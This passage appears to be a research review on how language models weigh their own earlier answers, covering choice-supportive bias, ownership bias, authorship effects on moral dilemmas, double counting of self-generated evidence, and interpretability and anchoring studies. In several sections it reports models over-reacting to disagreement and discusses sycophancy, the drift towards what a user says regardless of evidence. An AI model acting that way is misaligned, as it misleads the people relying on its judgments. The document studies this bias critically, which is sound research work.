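Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13.1 per cent of cases when its first answer was visible and in 32.5 per cent when it was hidden. With the answer visible, the model switched only after opposing advice, and did so 39.2 per cent of the time. With the answer hidden, it switched 85.0 per cent of the time after opposing advice and almost never after agreeing advice. The overall average implies that it also switched in roughly 12 per cent of cases with blank advice. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the changes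 after blank advice to random sampling and small differences in the prompt, so a visible answer partly just made the model more consistent, which isn't obviously a fault.

The confidence scores are better evidence of a bias. Each score in this table is the model's average final confidence minus the ideal observer's, so a positive score means overconfidence.

| Advice | First answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
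|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | hidden | 0.001 | −0.079 | −0.154 |
| Blank | shown | 0.210 | 0.144 | 0.136 |
| Agrees | hidden | 0.051 | 0.027 | −0.015 |
| Agrees | shown | 0.090 | 0.069 | 0.047 |
| Disagrees | hidden | −0.300 | −0.338 | −0.312 |
| Disagrees | shown | 0.086 | 0.007 | −0.250 |

When the advice was blank, Gemma 3 12B's confidence was almost exactly right if its answer was hidden but 0.21 too high if its answer was visible. The visible answer added no information except which letter the model had chosen. Kumaran and colleagues call this overconfidence choice-supportive bias, after a similar effect in people.

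GPT-4o lost 0.154 of confidence when its answer was hidden and it received no advice, perhaps because the prompt told it that it could change its answer. That loss makes up about half of the difference between its two blank-advice scores, and the rest is a gain when the answer was shown. The researchers could not get probabilities from o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, but it changed its answer in 18.1 per cent of cases with the answer visible and 42.6 per cent with it hidden.

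### Too much weight on disagreement

When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice changed Gemma 3 12B's confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes's rule requires, and agreeing advice changed it 1.1 times as much. The ratios were 3.40 and 1.26 for Gemma 3 27B, and 2.44 and 1.08 for GPT-4o. When Gemma 3 12B's answer was visible, the ratio for opposing advice was still 2.0 after the researchers subtracted the average boost from seeing the answer.

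In an ordinary chat the model can see its earlier answer, so both errors occur at once. In the Gemma models they roughly cancel, as the last row of the table shows. Gemma 3 27B's average confidence ended up very close to the ideal, even though it weighed the advice incorrectly. GPT-4o over-reacted to disagreement much more than it over-trusted its own answer. After opposing advice, it abandoned its answer in 83.8 per cent of cases when it could see that answer, only slightly less than the 87.9 per cent when it couldn't.

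A further analysis shows how little it took to move Gemma 3 12B. An ideal observer facing an opposing adviser should be undecided when its own confidence equals the adviser's accuracy. At 60 per cent accuracy, for example, it should switch if its confidence is below 0.60 and otherwise stay. With its answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B stopped switching most of the time only when its initial confidence exceeded these levels:

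| Accuracy of the opposing adviser | Level for an ideal observer | Level for Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

An adviser with 50 per cent accuracy on a two-option question is no better than chance, as the prompt pointed out, so its answer is uninformative. Yet the model usually followed that answer when its own initial confidence was below 0.77. We would expect the opposite from a model that reads uninformative evidence as support for its first opinion, although here the model couldn't see that opinion.

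### How much of the asymmetry comes from the scale

The contrast between 2.58 and 1.1 seems to show that these models over-react to disagreement but respond to agreement about correctly. Part of the contrast may come from measuring changes in plain probability, since a confident model's probability can fall much further than it can rise.

Suppose a model counts every piece of advice twice, whether the advice agrees or disagrees with its answer. Its initial confidence is 0.90, and the adviser is 80 per cent accurate. Disagreement should lower its confidence to 0.69 but lowers it to 0.36, a fall 2.6 times as large as it should be. Agreement should raise it to 0.973 but raises it to 0.993, a rise only 1.3 times as large as it should be. The two errors are the same size in log-odds, but the ratios look like evidence of a special sensitivity to contradiction. With an initial confidence of 0.75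 and a 70 per cent accurate adviser, the ratios are 2.1 and 1.5, so double counting probably can't explain all of the reported difference. Kumaran and colleagues also plot their results in log-odds, but they calculate the ratios from probabilities.

Kumaran and colleagues argue that sycophancy, the tendency to move towards what a user says regardless of the evidence, can't fully account for their results, because a sycophantic model would give too much weight to agreement as well as disagreement. But such a model could produce a fairly similar pair of ratios, and they themselves suggest that training on human preferences may make models too deferential. The models fairly clearly over-reacted to disagreement, but it is less clear whether they were responding to contradiction or deferring to any adviser who offered an answer. When the first answer was hidden, the prompt contained only the adviser's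 answer, so the model had no record of being contradicted.

### Copying, context and another model's answer

Kumaran and colleagues tested three other explanations for the effect of a visible answer. The simplest is that the model copies the answer's letter without looking at the question again. They asked the model which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task it could do without error, and put a wrong answer in the transcript as the model's own. The model changed this answer 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8.8 per cent when the transcript showed its real answer, so it does take the question into account. The result is weaker evidence about harder questions, where a model that can't tell which option is right might well copy its earlier answer. Even on this trivial task, the model kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time, though in some of those cases an adviser had endorsed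 the mistake.

Another possibility is that anything written in the prompt outweighs what the model recalls from its training. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities with four-letter names and listed them with their latitudes in the prompt, so that it contained the facts as well as the earlier answer. The effect was about as large as before. The model changed its answer in 17.2 per cent of cases when its earlier answer was visible and 33.2 per cent when it was hidden.

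The third test checked whether it matters whose answer the model sees. The researchers told the model that the original answer came from a different language model of similar size. The model then changed the answer in 33.2 per cent of cases when it could see that answer and 31.3 per cent when it couldn't, which was no longer a significant difference. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the models have a drive to be consistent with themselves, beyond *anchoring*, the pull that any earlier answer might exert.

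An ideal observer would do the reverse, because another model's answer is a second opinion that carries some information if that model does better than chance, while the model's own letter carries none. Giving weight to the letter only when it is one's own is therefore hard to defend, at least in a model that answers immediately. A model such as o1-preview reasons before answering, so its earlier letter may reflect reasoning that is no longer in the transcript, which would be a better reason to keep it.

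However, the new prompt changed the author's name and also added a warning that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which is a reason to discount its answer. The original prompt had no such warning about the model's own accuracy. Adding the same warning there would show how much of the change came from it.

The basic pattern extends beyond latitudes. The researchers fitted a statistical model to Gemma 3 12B's behaviour on four-option factual questions, using its initial confidence, the advice it received and whether its answer was visible. The fitted model also predicted Gemma's choices and confidence well on a set of mathematics problems.

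### What the study can show about confirmation bias

Kumaran and colleagues found that the models they tested gave more weight to information that contradicted their choices than to information that agreed with them. This is the opposite of confirmation bias as the paper defines it, so they conclude that the models showed no such bias, at least under these conditions.

The most important condition for this conclusion is the one where the model sees its own answer and then receives agreeing advice. In most of those cases its confidence was already above 0.9, so it could hardly rise further, however much weight the model gave the advice. Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge this ceiling effect and rely instead on the condition where the answer was hidden, in which the model gave agreeing advice about the right weight. But in that condition the model's input contains no earlier answer to confirm,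 so it can serve only as a baseline for confirmatory reading.

The advice was also nearly always clear. An adviser that names an option and is 80 per cent accurate leaves little room for interpretation, and blank advice gives the model no evidence to interpret. Testing confirmatory reading on a latitude question would require ambiguous evidence, such as a traveller's remark that the city has mild winters, which a model could take either way. The rise of 0.21 after blank advice shows the effect of a visible answer by itself, but it doesn't show how the model would interpret such a remark.

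The rise in confidence when a model sees its own answer makes the experiment harder to interpret. Suppose a tester shows a model its own answer, then adds an inconclusive report, and the model's confidence goes up by 0.2. The model may have read the report as support, or seeing its own answer may have caused the whole increase before the report had any effect. To distinguish these, the tester needs a condition that shows the answer without a report, and should compare the two conditions in log-odds because confidence can't exceed 1.

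The adviser with 50 per cent accuracy comes closer to a test of ambiguous evidence. When the model can see its earlier answer, one could test whether this adviser's agreement raises the model's log-odds by more than its disagreement lowers them. Kumaran and colleagues ran these conditions, but the average scores and ratios combine advisers of different accuracies, so they don't isolate this case. The ratio also can't be calculated for this adviser, because the ideal change is zero.

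### The same answer in the user's turn

The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models might behave differently. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested whether models are more confident in an answer simply because it is presented as their own, though they did not repeat the experiment with advice. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, and put an answer in either the model's or the user's turn of the transcript. They then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. They did this for all four options of each question, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong.

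They measured confidence in three ways: as the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether the answer was correct, as a percentage it stated, and as a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high". Averaged over six open-weight models, confidence was higher by 0.16, 0.18 and 0.27 respectively when the answer appeared in the model's own turn. The effect varied widely between models. In stated percentages, the increase was 0.35 for Qwen3 30B and less than 0.02 for Llama 3.1 70B. For GPT-5.2, the increases on the three measures were 0.08, 0.11 and 0.22. Similar differences appeared on mathematics problems and on factual questions without listed options.

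Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this *ownership bias*, and suggest that the model treats having produced an answer as a sign that it was confident in it. That inference is somewhat reasonable in normal use, because the answers in a model's turn are the ones it picked, and they are right more often than an option chosen at random. In the MMLU experiment, this no longer holds, because every option is attributed to the model, one at a time. The experiment clearly shows that attribution matters, but it may exaggerate the harm attribution does in practice.

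They also argue that the result is evidence against sycophancy, since a sycophantic model should have more confidence in the user's answer. The prompt doesn't quite support this. In the user's turn, the answer appeared as part of "a multiple-choice question (with answer)", so nobody claimed to believe it. The wording also changed from "your answer" to "the answer".

The meaning of a higher stated confidence is also uncertain. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), eight models answered questions, stated their confidence, and then chose either to let a user see the answer or to withdraw it and say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice (the "commitment" in the title) better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The gap averaged 0.16 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. Confidence calculated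 from the probabilities of the answer options, the measure used in the 2025 study, showed no such gap on average.

So when a model states more confidence in an answer because it appears to be its own, it may be expressing some readiness to stand by the answer as well as a belief that it is correct. This can't fully explain ownership bias, because the bias also appears in the probability of "true", and on the mathematics problems it was largest in that measure. But studies that rely on stated confidence alone are weaker evidence about belief than studies that use the probabilities of the answers themselves.

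### Essays about Vladimir Putin

Other experiments used a method from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people are thought to feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. People who write an essay for a position they oppose often move towards it, especially if they think they chose to write the essay. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or an unrelated one about the normal distribution. They then asked it to rate Putin's leadership and effect on Russia, telling it to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge.

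GPT-4o's ratings followed its essays closely. In a second experiment with 900 runs, the researchers assigned the model a side for some of the essays. For the others, they told it that it could freely choose a side, but that one side would be more useful to them. When they assigned the side, the average rating after a favourable essay was 1.76 standard deviations higher than after an unfavourable one. When they offered a choice, the difference was 2.32 standard deviations. Another model, Claude 3.5, scored the essays for quality and tone, and adjusting for these scores did not noticeably reduce the effect of choice.

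Lehr and colleagues see this as a functional analogue of a human self. They accept that a favourable essay might make later text more favourable simply because it is in the context, but they argue that this effect would not depend on whether the model had a choice. However, about three-quarters of the difference between the two essays was present even when the model had no choice, whereas people who are ordered to write an essay usually change their views little. The researchers concede that this three-quarters may be an ordinary effect of the context.

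In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) reject the argument about choice. They point out that a prompt affects a language model only through its context, so no further experiment could rule out the context as an explanation. The offer of a choice is itself text, and it was still in the transcript when GPT-4o rated Putin. An earlier version of the paper also reports that an essay's slant shifts GPT-4o's ratings no matter who wrote the essay. If so, the model is sensitive to the essay's content, and authorship isn't needed to explain the shift. In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues answer that they have new data that invalidate this claim, and that they never attributed sentience to the model.

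The original experiment can't settle the dispute, because GPT-4o wrote the essay in every condition. Varying the choice shows whether the model responds to being told that it chose, not whether it responds to being the author. An effect of choice has some independent support. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang et al., 2025) found that choice-supportive bias increased when agents built on language models perceived themselves to be in control, though the bias depended heavily on the prompt and may be weaker in larger models. An experiment that keeps the text the same and changes the name attached to it is much more useful than the essays for testing whether authorship matters.

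### One position credited to three sources

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, ran such an experiment on eight models, using 78 moral dilemmas. Each model first judged each dilemma on a seven-point scale. The researchers then presented the dilemma again with a position the model had not favoured. They described this position as the previous answer of the model itself, the user, or another AI, and counted how often the model then gave it a higher probability than its original position.

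In the older models the source made a large difference:

| Model | Credited to the model | Credited to the user | Credited to another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100% | 100% | 61% |

In nine cases out of ten, GPT-4o adopted a position it had not favoured after reading that the position was its own. It can't have been remembering its reasons for the answer, because there were none. In a smaller test on 20 dilemmas, Wang and Koch varied the wording and traced the effect mainly to the word "your". GPT-4o adopted the position 80.6 per cent of the time with the phrase "Note that your previous answer was", but only 13.3 per cent of the time without "your". Removing "Note that" and keeping "your" also lowered GPT-4o's rate, to 24.2 per cent, but made no significant difference when results were pooled over the four models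 in the test.

The effect was much weaker in the five models that Wang and Koch class as newer. When the prompt presented the position as the model's own earlier answer, GPT-5.4 adopted it 12 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 19 per cent and Qwen-3.7-Max 42 per cent. The difference between crediting the model and crediting another AI ranged from 5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 27 for Qwen-3.7-Max, but it still had the same direction in all five. The newer models are also mostly more capable, so the results don't show whether capability or some change in training weakened the effect.

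These results make it risky to assume that the biases Kumaran and colleagues found in Gemma 3 and GPT-4o are as strong in current models. GPT-5.2's ownership bias on factual questions suggests that they haven't disappeared, but the two measures are different. A model can report more confidence in an answer because the answer is in its own turn, and still refuse to adopt a position it never held. Moral dilemmas are also a special case, because they have no correct answer to check against and someone asked the same moral question twice has a good reason to be consistent.

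Wang and Koch then tested whether models kept the planted position after reading an opposing argument. Where a model had adopted the position, they presented the dilemma again, restated the position with the same attribution, and added an argument for the model's original view. Seven of the eight models still preferred the planted position in only 26 to 47 per cent of these cases, while Qwen-2.5 did so in 86 per cent. In the models with enough cases to compare, the source no longer made a difference. Authorship had strongly affected whether GPT-4o adopted a position, but GPT-4o then kept it about 24 per cent of the time whether the prompt credited the position to GPT-4o, the user or another AI. One argument usually reversed most of the models, just as one opposing adviser usually reversed GPT-4o on latitudes. Here, though, the argument favoured the model's original view, and there is no ideal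 observer for a moral dilemma, so the results don't establish that the models over-reacted.

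## The case that an earlier answer is only more context

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text from the text before it. An earlier answer in the transcript should therefore affect what the model writes next, even if the model has no drive to defend itself. In most written conversations, someone who calls chess a sport doesn't deny it two lines later, so a good predictor will usually continue with text that agrees with the earlier answer.

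Kumaran and colleagues' control, which credited the answer to another model, counts against the strict version of this view, in which the source makes no difference. The results from Wang and Koch's moral dilemmas do too. But the name attached to an answer is also text, and people in written conversations agree with themselves more often than with others. A model trained to predict text could therefore learn to give more weight to answers labelled as its own without having a self to protect. This looser version of the view can fit almost any result, unless it specifies in advance which parts of the input will matter and in which direction.

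The idea that an earlier answer is only more context explains a result in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. At each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier outputs with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The larger that share, the more often the model got the 100th addition wrong, even though the researchers scored each addition only on whether the model added correctly to the previous total. They suggest that a model trained to continue text will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. A drive to defend earlier answers wouldn't explain this, because each turn requires a new total. Larger models were just as prone to the effect, but models in reasoning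 mode didn't show it.

### An answer as a summary of lost reasoning

Treating an earlier answer as context can also be rational. Someone who worked through a long calculation yesterday and kept only the result has good reason to trust that result over a quick guess today. A model's earlier answer might likewise summarise reasoning that is no longer in the transcript.

Whether this applies depends on how the model produced the answer. Suppose it answered A at once, with a confidence of 0.75, and now looks at the same question again. Let K stand for everything it can draw on, which is the same both times. Under Bayes's rule, its earlier answer should change its odds on A by this likelihood ratio:

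P(model answers A | K, A is true) / P(model answers A | K, A is false)

Once K is fixed, the model's choice depends only on chance, so it is independent of which answer is true. The ratio is therefore 1, and the confidence should stay at 0.75.

A model that instead treats its own answer as advice from an independent, equally reliable adviser counts the same evidence twice. It multiplies its odds of 3 to 1 by 3 again and reaches 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.90. Counting evidence twice in this way adds at most about 0.15 to a probability. In Kumaran and colleagues' latitude quiz, when the models could see their own answer and received blank advice, the overconfidence of Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o was just under this limit, but Gemma 3 12B's was well over it. On at least some questions, Gemma 3 12B must therefore have given its own answer more weight than an independent adviser of equal ability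 would deserve.

The argument assumes that a model assigns the same probability each time it is given the same question. But small changes in the prompt shift the probability, so an earlier answer is a second noisy estimate based on the same knowledge. Combining the two estimates helps a little, though usually less than adding an estimate from a source with different information.

An earlier answer carries information if the model had access to something then that it lacks now. It may have run a search, or reasoned for several pages, before the application deleted everything except the conclusion. Suppose that process is right 90 per cent of the time and produced A, while the model's quick impression now gives B a probability of 0.6. If their errors are independent, the odds on A should be (0.4/0.6) × 9, or 6 to 1. The model should keep A with a confidence of about 0.86, but an observer who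 saw only the quick impression would mistake this for stubbornness.

Even a well-founded answer supplies its information only once. A later, uninformative laboratory report still has a likelihood ratio of 1. The lost reasoning behind answer A can therefore justify high confidence in A and sticking with it, but not a further rise in confidence when the report arrives.

### Why a text predictor would count its own words as evidence

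Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain how double counting could arise from prediction alone. Suppose one box holds a prize, another holds a frog, and an expert knows where the prize is. A model that learns from records of the expert will correctly predict that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. If the model then has to choose a box without being told where the prize is, it picks one at random. The record of that choice looks just like one of the expert's, so the model predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, although the correct probability is a half.

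The mistake is to treat one's own action as an observation. Write θ for the hidden fact, *a* for the action and *o* for what happens next. A model that takes its own action for the expert's calculates

P(θ | *a*, *o*) ∝ P(θ) × P(*a* | θ) × P(*o* | θ, *a*)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The correct calculation leaves out the middle term, P(*a* | θ), because an action that the model chose without knowing θ is no evidence about θ.

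*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example for language models. A model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper may guess "Maxwell" when asked. People who name an author in writing usually know who it is, so the model then continues as if Maxwell were known to be the author.

A simulation by Ortega and colleagues shows that a model that treats its own choices as evidence can become more confident in a choice that fails. A gambler faces five slot machines, the best of which pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert in the records picks the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. A model that mistakes its own choice of machine 3 for the expert's multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best, against any other machine, by 0.6/0.1, or 6. If machine 3 then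 fails to pay, the model correctly multiplies those odds by 0.25/0.75, or 1/3, so the choice and the failure together double them. In one run the model played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although it wasn't the best machine and paid out only five times. Models that didn't treat their own choices as evidence ended up playing mostly the best machine.

The same arithmetic shows how a model could become more confident after an uninformative report without misreading it. If the model restates its answer after every report, each report contributes a factor of 1 and each restatement a factor of 6. This would look like confirmatory reading to an outsider. Testers can prevent it by asking for an answer only after all the reports are in. Ortega and colleagues expect the error to matter most when observations are ambiguous, since clear evidence soon outweighs it.

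Treating an earlier answer as evidence may also contribute to the drift that He and colleagues measured with the Martingale Score. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.75 and treats any written answer as 80 per cent reliable. If it draws its answer at random from its own prediction of what will be written, its belief in A will still average 0.75, so the martingale property holds, even though the model becomes more confident in whatever it wrote in each run. But if it always writes its most likely answer, it will write A and move to 0.92 every time, so its beliefs will drift towards its initial leaning even if it has no drive to defend it.

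Real models fit this idealised picture only roughly. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) had older models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4, continue a series of simulated coin tosses and then base their next predictions on their own continuations. Most models' average prediction stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor over short continuations, but often left that range over longer ones.

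Training a model to predict the same text better wouldn't stop the double counting, because its predictions about human writers are already correct. Douglas and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions removes the error, and they confirm this with small models that play simple games. Developers do something similar when they train chat models on the models' own replies, so on this account chat models should double count less than models that have only learned to predict text.

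### One forced answer, then a different question

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) looked inside 22 open-weight models, whose internal calculations anyone can inspect, to find out how one answer affects the next. The models come from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families and range from 0.5 to 73 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Nineteen are instruction-tuned, meaning their developers trained them further to follow instructions. The other three are base models, which haven't had this training.

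Armstrong chose 120 subjects, including activities, foods, animals and social groups, and wrote six yes/no questions about each. For chess, these included whether it is a sport, whether it is a game and whether it is physically demanding. Pairing each subject's questions in both orders gave 3,600 pairs. In the system prompt, Armstrong instructed the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey. After the first question, Armstrong inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's reply, then asked the second question. The "Yes" and "No" versions of each transcript differed in exactly one token, the unit of text that a model processes, so any difference in the second answer must come from that token.

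Armstrong calls the difference the *coupling* of the two questions:

coupling = log-odds of "yes" after a first "yes" − log-odds of "yes" after a first "no"

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 after a first "yes" and 0.5 after a first "no", the coupling is about 0.41.

Changing the first answer moved the probability of "yes" to the second question by 0.06 to 0.22 on average in 21 of the models, and by 0.71 in the smallest Qwen3 model. In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, a first "yes" made a second "yes" less likely for most pairs of questions. This pattern rules out the simplest explanation, that models just repeat the word they used last. Some of the decreases are sensible, since someone who calls a tomato a fruit is less likely to call it a vegetable.

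### The commitment direction

For each token, a model keeps a long list of numbers that every layer of the network reads and adds to. Armstrong recorded this list at the answer token in both versions of the transcript and subtracted one from the other. The result is the *commitment direction* of a question *q* at a given layer:

*d*(*q*) = *h*(Yes; *q*) − *h*(No; *q*)

Here *h* is the list of numbers representing the model's internal state at the answer token. Two questions have similar commitment directions if switching the answer from "No" to "Yes" changes *h* in much the same way for both.

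Armstrong tested this similarity on subjects held out from the rest of the analysis and found that it predicted the coupling between two questions. The rank correlations ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 and tended to be higher in larger models. Similar wording can't fully explain them, because they remained between 0.27 and 0.68 after Armstrong controlled for the similarity of the questions' text and of the model's state before it answered. The correlation was weaker when the model was less sure of the second answer. In the instruction-tuned models, it averaged 0.75 for second questions that the model would have answered with at least 0.99 confidence when asked alone, about two-thirds of the total, and 0.53 for those with confidence below 0.9.

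For each model, Armstrong then averaged the commitment directions from many questions into one shared direction and removed it from the model's internal states across a band of layers. This left at most 17 per cent of the coupling in any model. Removing a random direction left at least 75 per cent, so the shared direction matters to the coupling.

It is less clear that the direction represents a commitment. Armstrong removed it at every token, including those of the second question. Removing it only at the first answer, in a single layer, left 16 to 88 per cent of the coupling. In some models the removal also changed answers to questions asked with no earlier answer in the transcript, and Armstrong concludes that the direction carries part of a model's general disposition to answer yes or no. All the first answers were in the model's own turn, so the experiment can't show whether a "yes"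 from the user would produce the same direction.

### How training and the system prompt reverse the effect

To test how later parts of the network use the direction, Armstrong added a fixed amount of it to the "No" version and checked how the second answer changed. In two of the three base models, this made "yes" more likely for every question. After instruction tuning, it made "yes" less likely for many questions. The table also gives the average change in the probability of "yes" when the first answer changes.

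| Model | Questions pushed towards "no": base | Questions pushed towards "no": tuned | Average change: base | Average change: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 49% | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21% | 43% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 14% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 0% | 96% | 0.07 | 0.17 |

The last two rows are different tuned versions of the same base model. If instruction tuning teaches models to discount their own words, as Douglas and colleagues' argument suggests, the average change should fall. It fell in only one of the three base models' tuned versions. This is a rough check at best, because the answers were forced and the second question always differed from the first.

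A new system prompt reversed the usual direction of the effect in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The share of its couplings that were positive was 12 per cent when the model played a survey respondent and 81 per cent when the prompt described it as a helpful assistant. The share changed by less than 18 percentage points in the other five models that Armstrong tested in both roles.

A general drive for self-consistency doesn't explain why one model would respond in opposite ways in these two roles. The context view fits better, since what usually follows a "yes" depends on the kind of conversation. But nobody used that view to predict that the survey role would make the couplings negative, so this explanation came after the fact.

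The survey role also makes it hard to say when a shift is a mistake. The model has to play a randomly selected adult without being told which one. If it first answers that most politicians are honest, that answer is information about the character, who will probably also call them trustworthy. Letting the first answer affect the second is then ordinary inference and doesn't count any evidence twice. The couplings measure how much the first answer mattered, but Armstrong had no ideal observer to compare the models with and so couldn't tell how large that effect should have been.

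The experiment also differs from ordinary use in ways that could change the result. Armstrong inserted the first answers, including some the model would not have given on its own, and answers a model chooses itself may have a different effect. The Qwen3 models ran with reasoning mode off, and reasoning removed the effect of past errors in Sinha and colleagues' arithmetic task. Most importantly, no new evidence arrived between the two questions, so the models had nothing ambiguous to interpret. The coupling could still distort a test of confirmatory reading. If a model has answered "yes" to one question and a tester then asks whether a report supports that answer, the earlier "yes" may shift the reply regardless of what the report contains.

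### Removing the direction as a remedy

Removing the shared direction from a working model would be a direct way to stop one answer from influencing the next. Armstrong measured the side effects with perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. Removing the direction at every token raised perplexity by no more than 9 per cent in 14 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, but by 81 per cent in Qwen3-32B and to 15 times its normal level in Gemma-2-27B. Gemma-2-27B also lost 23 percentage points on the MMLU knowledge test.

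Most of this damage came from intervening at the first token of the input. Many models direct a large share of their attention to that token whatever it is, and their internal numbers there can be extremely large. When Armstrong left the first token alone, perplexity rose by at most 1.3 per cent in 18 models and by 10 per cent in Gemma-2-27B, and MMLU scores fell by at most 3.5 points. No more than 14 per cent of the coupling remained.

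Even this gentler version changed many answers to single questions in some models. Qwen3-1.7B kept only 60 per cent of its original yes/no answers and Qwen3-4B 66 per cent, although 16 of the 19 models kept at least 90 per cent. The method would also remove useful connections between answers, such as the one between calling a tomato a fruit and not calling it a vegetable. It has not yet been tested as a remedy for confirmatory reading. Armstrong also didn't test it on tasks that require consistency across turns, and advises against using it on a task without evaluating it there first.

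### Circuits for irrelevant numbers

If an earlier answer is just more context, it might affect a model through the same internal parts as other text that shouldn't matter, such as an irrelevant number in a test of anchoring. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, put a sentence about a slot machine stopping on some number before each of 100 factual questions with numerical answers. In all four models they tested, answers shifted towards that number. They searched for the *circuit* behind this effect, meaning a small set of internal connections that can reproduce most of it.

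About two-thirds of the most important 5 per cent of connections were the same for low and high numbers. A circuit found with low numbers worked almost as well for high ones, and vice versa. Circuits carried over less reliably between base and instruction-tuned versions of a model. With low numbers, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B recovered 92 per cent of the effect with its own circuit but only 29 per cent with the tuned version's, although the two versions shared about as many connections as low and high numbers did.

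In both this study and Armstrong's, instruction tuning changed how the models used the information, and the effects appeared in similar layers. Owusu and colleagues found that the slot-machine number had its effect mostly in the middle and late layers of Qwen2.5-7B and in the earlier layers of Llama-3.1-8B. In Armstrong's study, information about the forced answer reached later tokens between layers 15 and 27 of 28 in the tuned Qwen2.5-7B, and between layers 4 and 20 of 32 in the tuned Llama-3.1-8B. The similarity might point to a shared mechanism, or it might only reflect where each family of models passes any information from earlier tokens to later ones.

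Another anchoring study, *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025), found that the first reply of the tuned Llama-3.1-8B barely influenced its final estimate. The researchers asked questions in two steps, such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then how many it has. The number and the words "higher" and "lower" in the question did influence the estimate, mainly in the model's early layers. In Armstrong's experiment, by contrast, the forced reply moved the same model's next answer by 0.17 on average. This difference is tentative because Huang and colleagues traced only six questions of this kind. Perhaps a model's earlier answer has less effect when the user has supplied a more specific cue.

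If anchoring and commitment share a mechanism, commitment is a special case of sensitivity to whatever is in the input, and methods that reduce anchoring should also weaken the influence of earlier answers. If the mechanisms are separate, a method that reduces one might not affect the other. Separate mechanisms wouldn't prove that models treat their own answers specially, though, because a "yes" and a number also differ in content. A better test would put the same "yes" in the user's turn, check whether it produces Armstrong's commitment direction, then remove that direction and ask the slot-machine questions again. If the user's "yes" produced the same direction, and removing it also weakened anchoring, the fact that the model gave the earlier answer itself would explain little of that answer's influence.

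## Tests with evidence that settles nothing

The three positions differ most clearly on what happens when a model has answered A and then receives an uninformative report. The view that models entrench their first answer predicts that the report itself will raise their confidence in A, while the view that they over-trust their own answers does not.

To test this, a researcher has to vary the model's commitment, use evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1, and measure both how the model reads that evidence and what it finally answers. None of the studies below does all three. Several show that models often treat information as significant when it should change nothing, but this *over-reading* can go in either direction. It is confirmatory reading only if it tilts towards whichever answer the model is committed to. In the earlier example of four misread items, belief in A rose from 0.75 to 0.94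 because every misreading favoured A. If three had favoured A and one had gone against it, belief would have ended at 0.87. With one in favour and three against, it would have ended at 0.57.

### Irrelevant findings in clinical cases

Medical educators use the *script concordance test*, in which new information may not matter. The candidate reads a short case and a proposed diagnosis or treatment, then learns one more finding. *Effects of two different instructional formats on scores and reliability* explains that candidates judge on a five-point scale whether the finding makes the proposal more likely, makes it less likely or leaves it unaffected. Examiners score the answers by their agreement with a panel of experts.

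Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and colleagues assembled 750 such questions from ten medical datasets. In their preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, they compared four models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. They then tested ten models for the version published in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025. *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, PcMED Project's summary of the published paper, reports that OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8 per cent, and that GPT-4o scored 63.9 per cent. Some models matched or beat the students on several of the exams, but none reached the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

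About 30 per cent of the questions contained a red herring, a finding that shouldn't change the diagnosis. The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds* reports that models treated these findings as significant roughly 90 per cent of the time, so they chose "no change" only about one time in ten. Someone picking at random from the five options would choose it twice as often. Clinicians recognised the red herrings and ignored them, though this is partly because expert panels supply the answer key.

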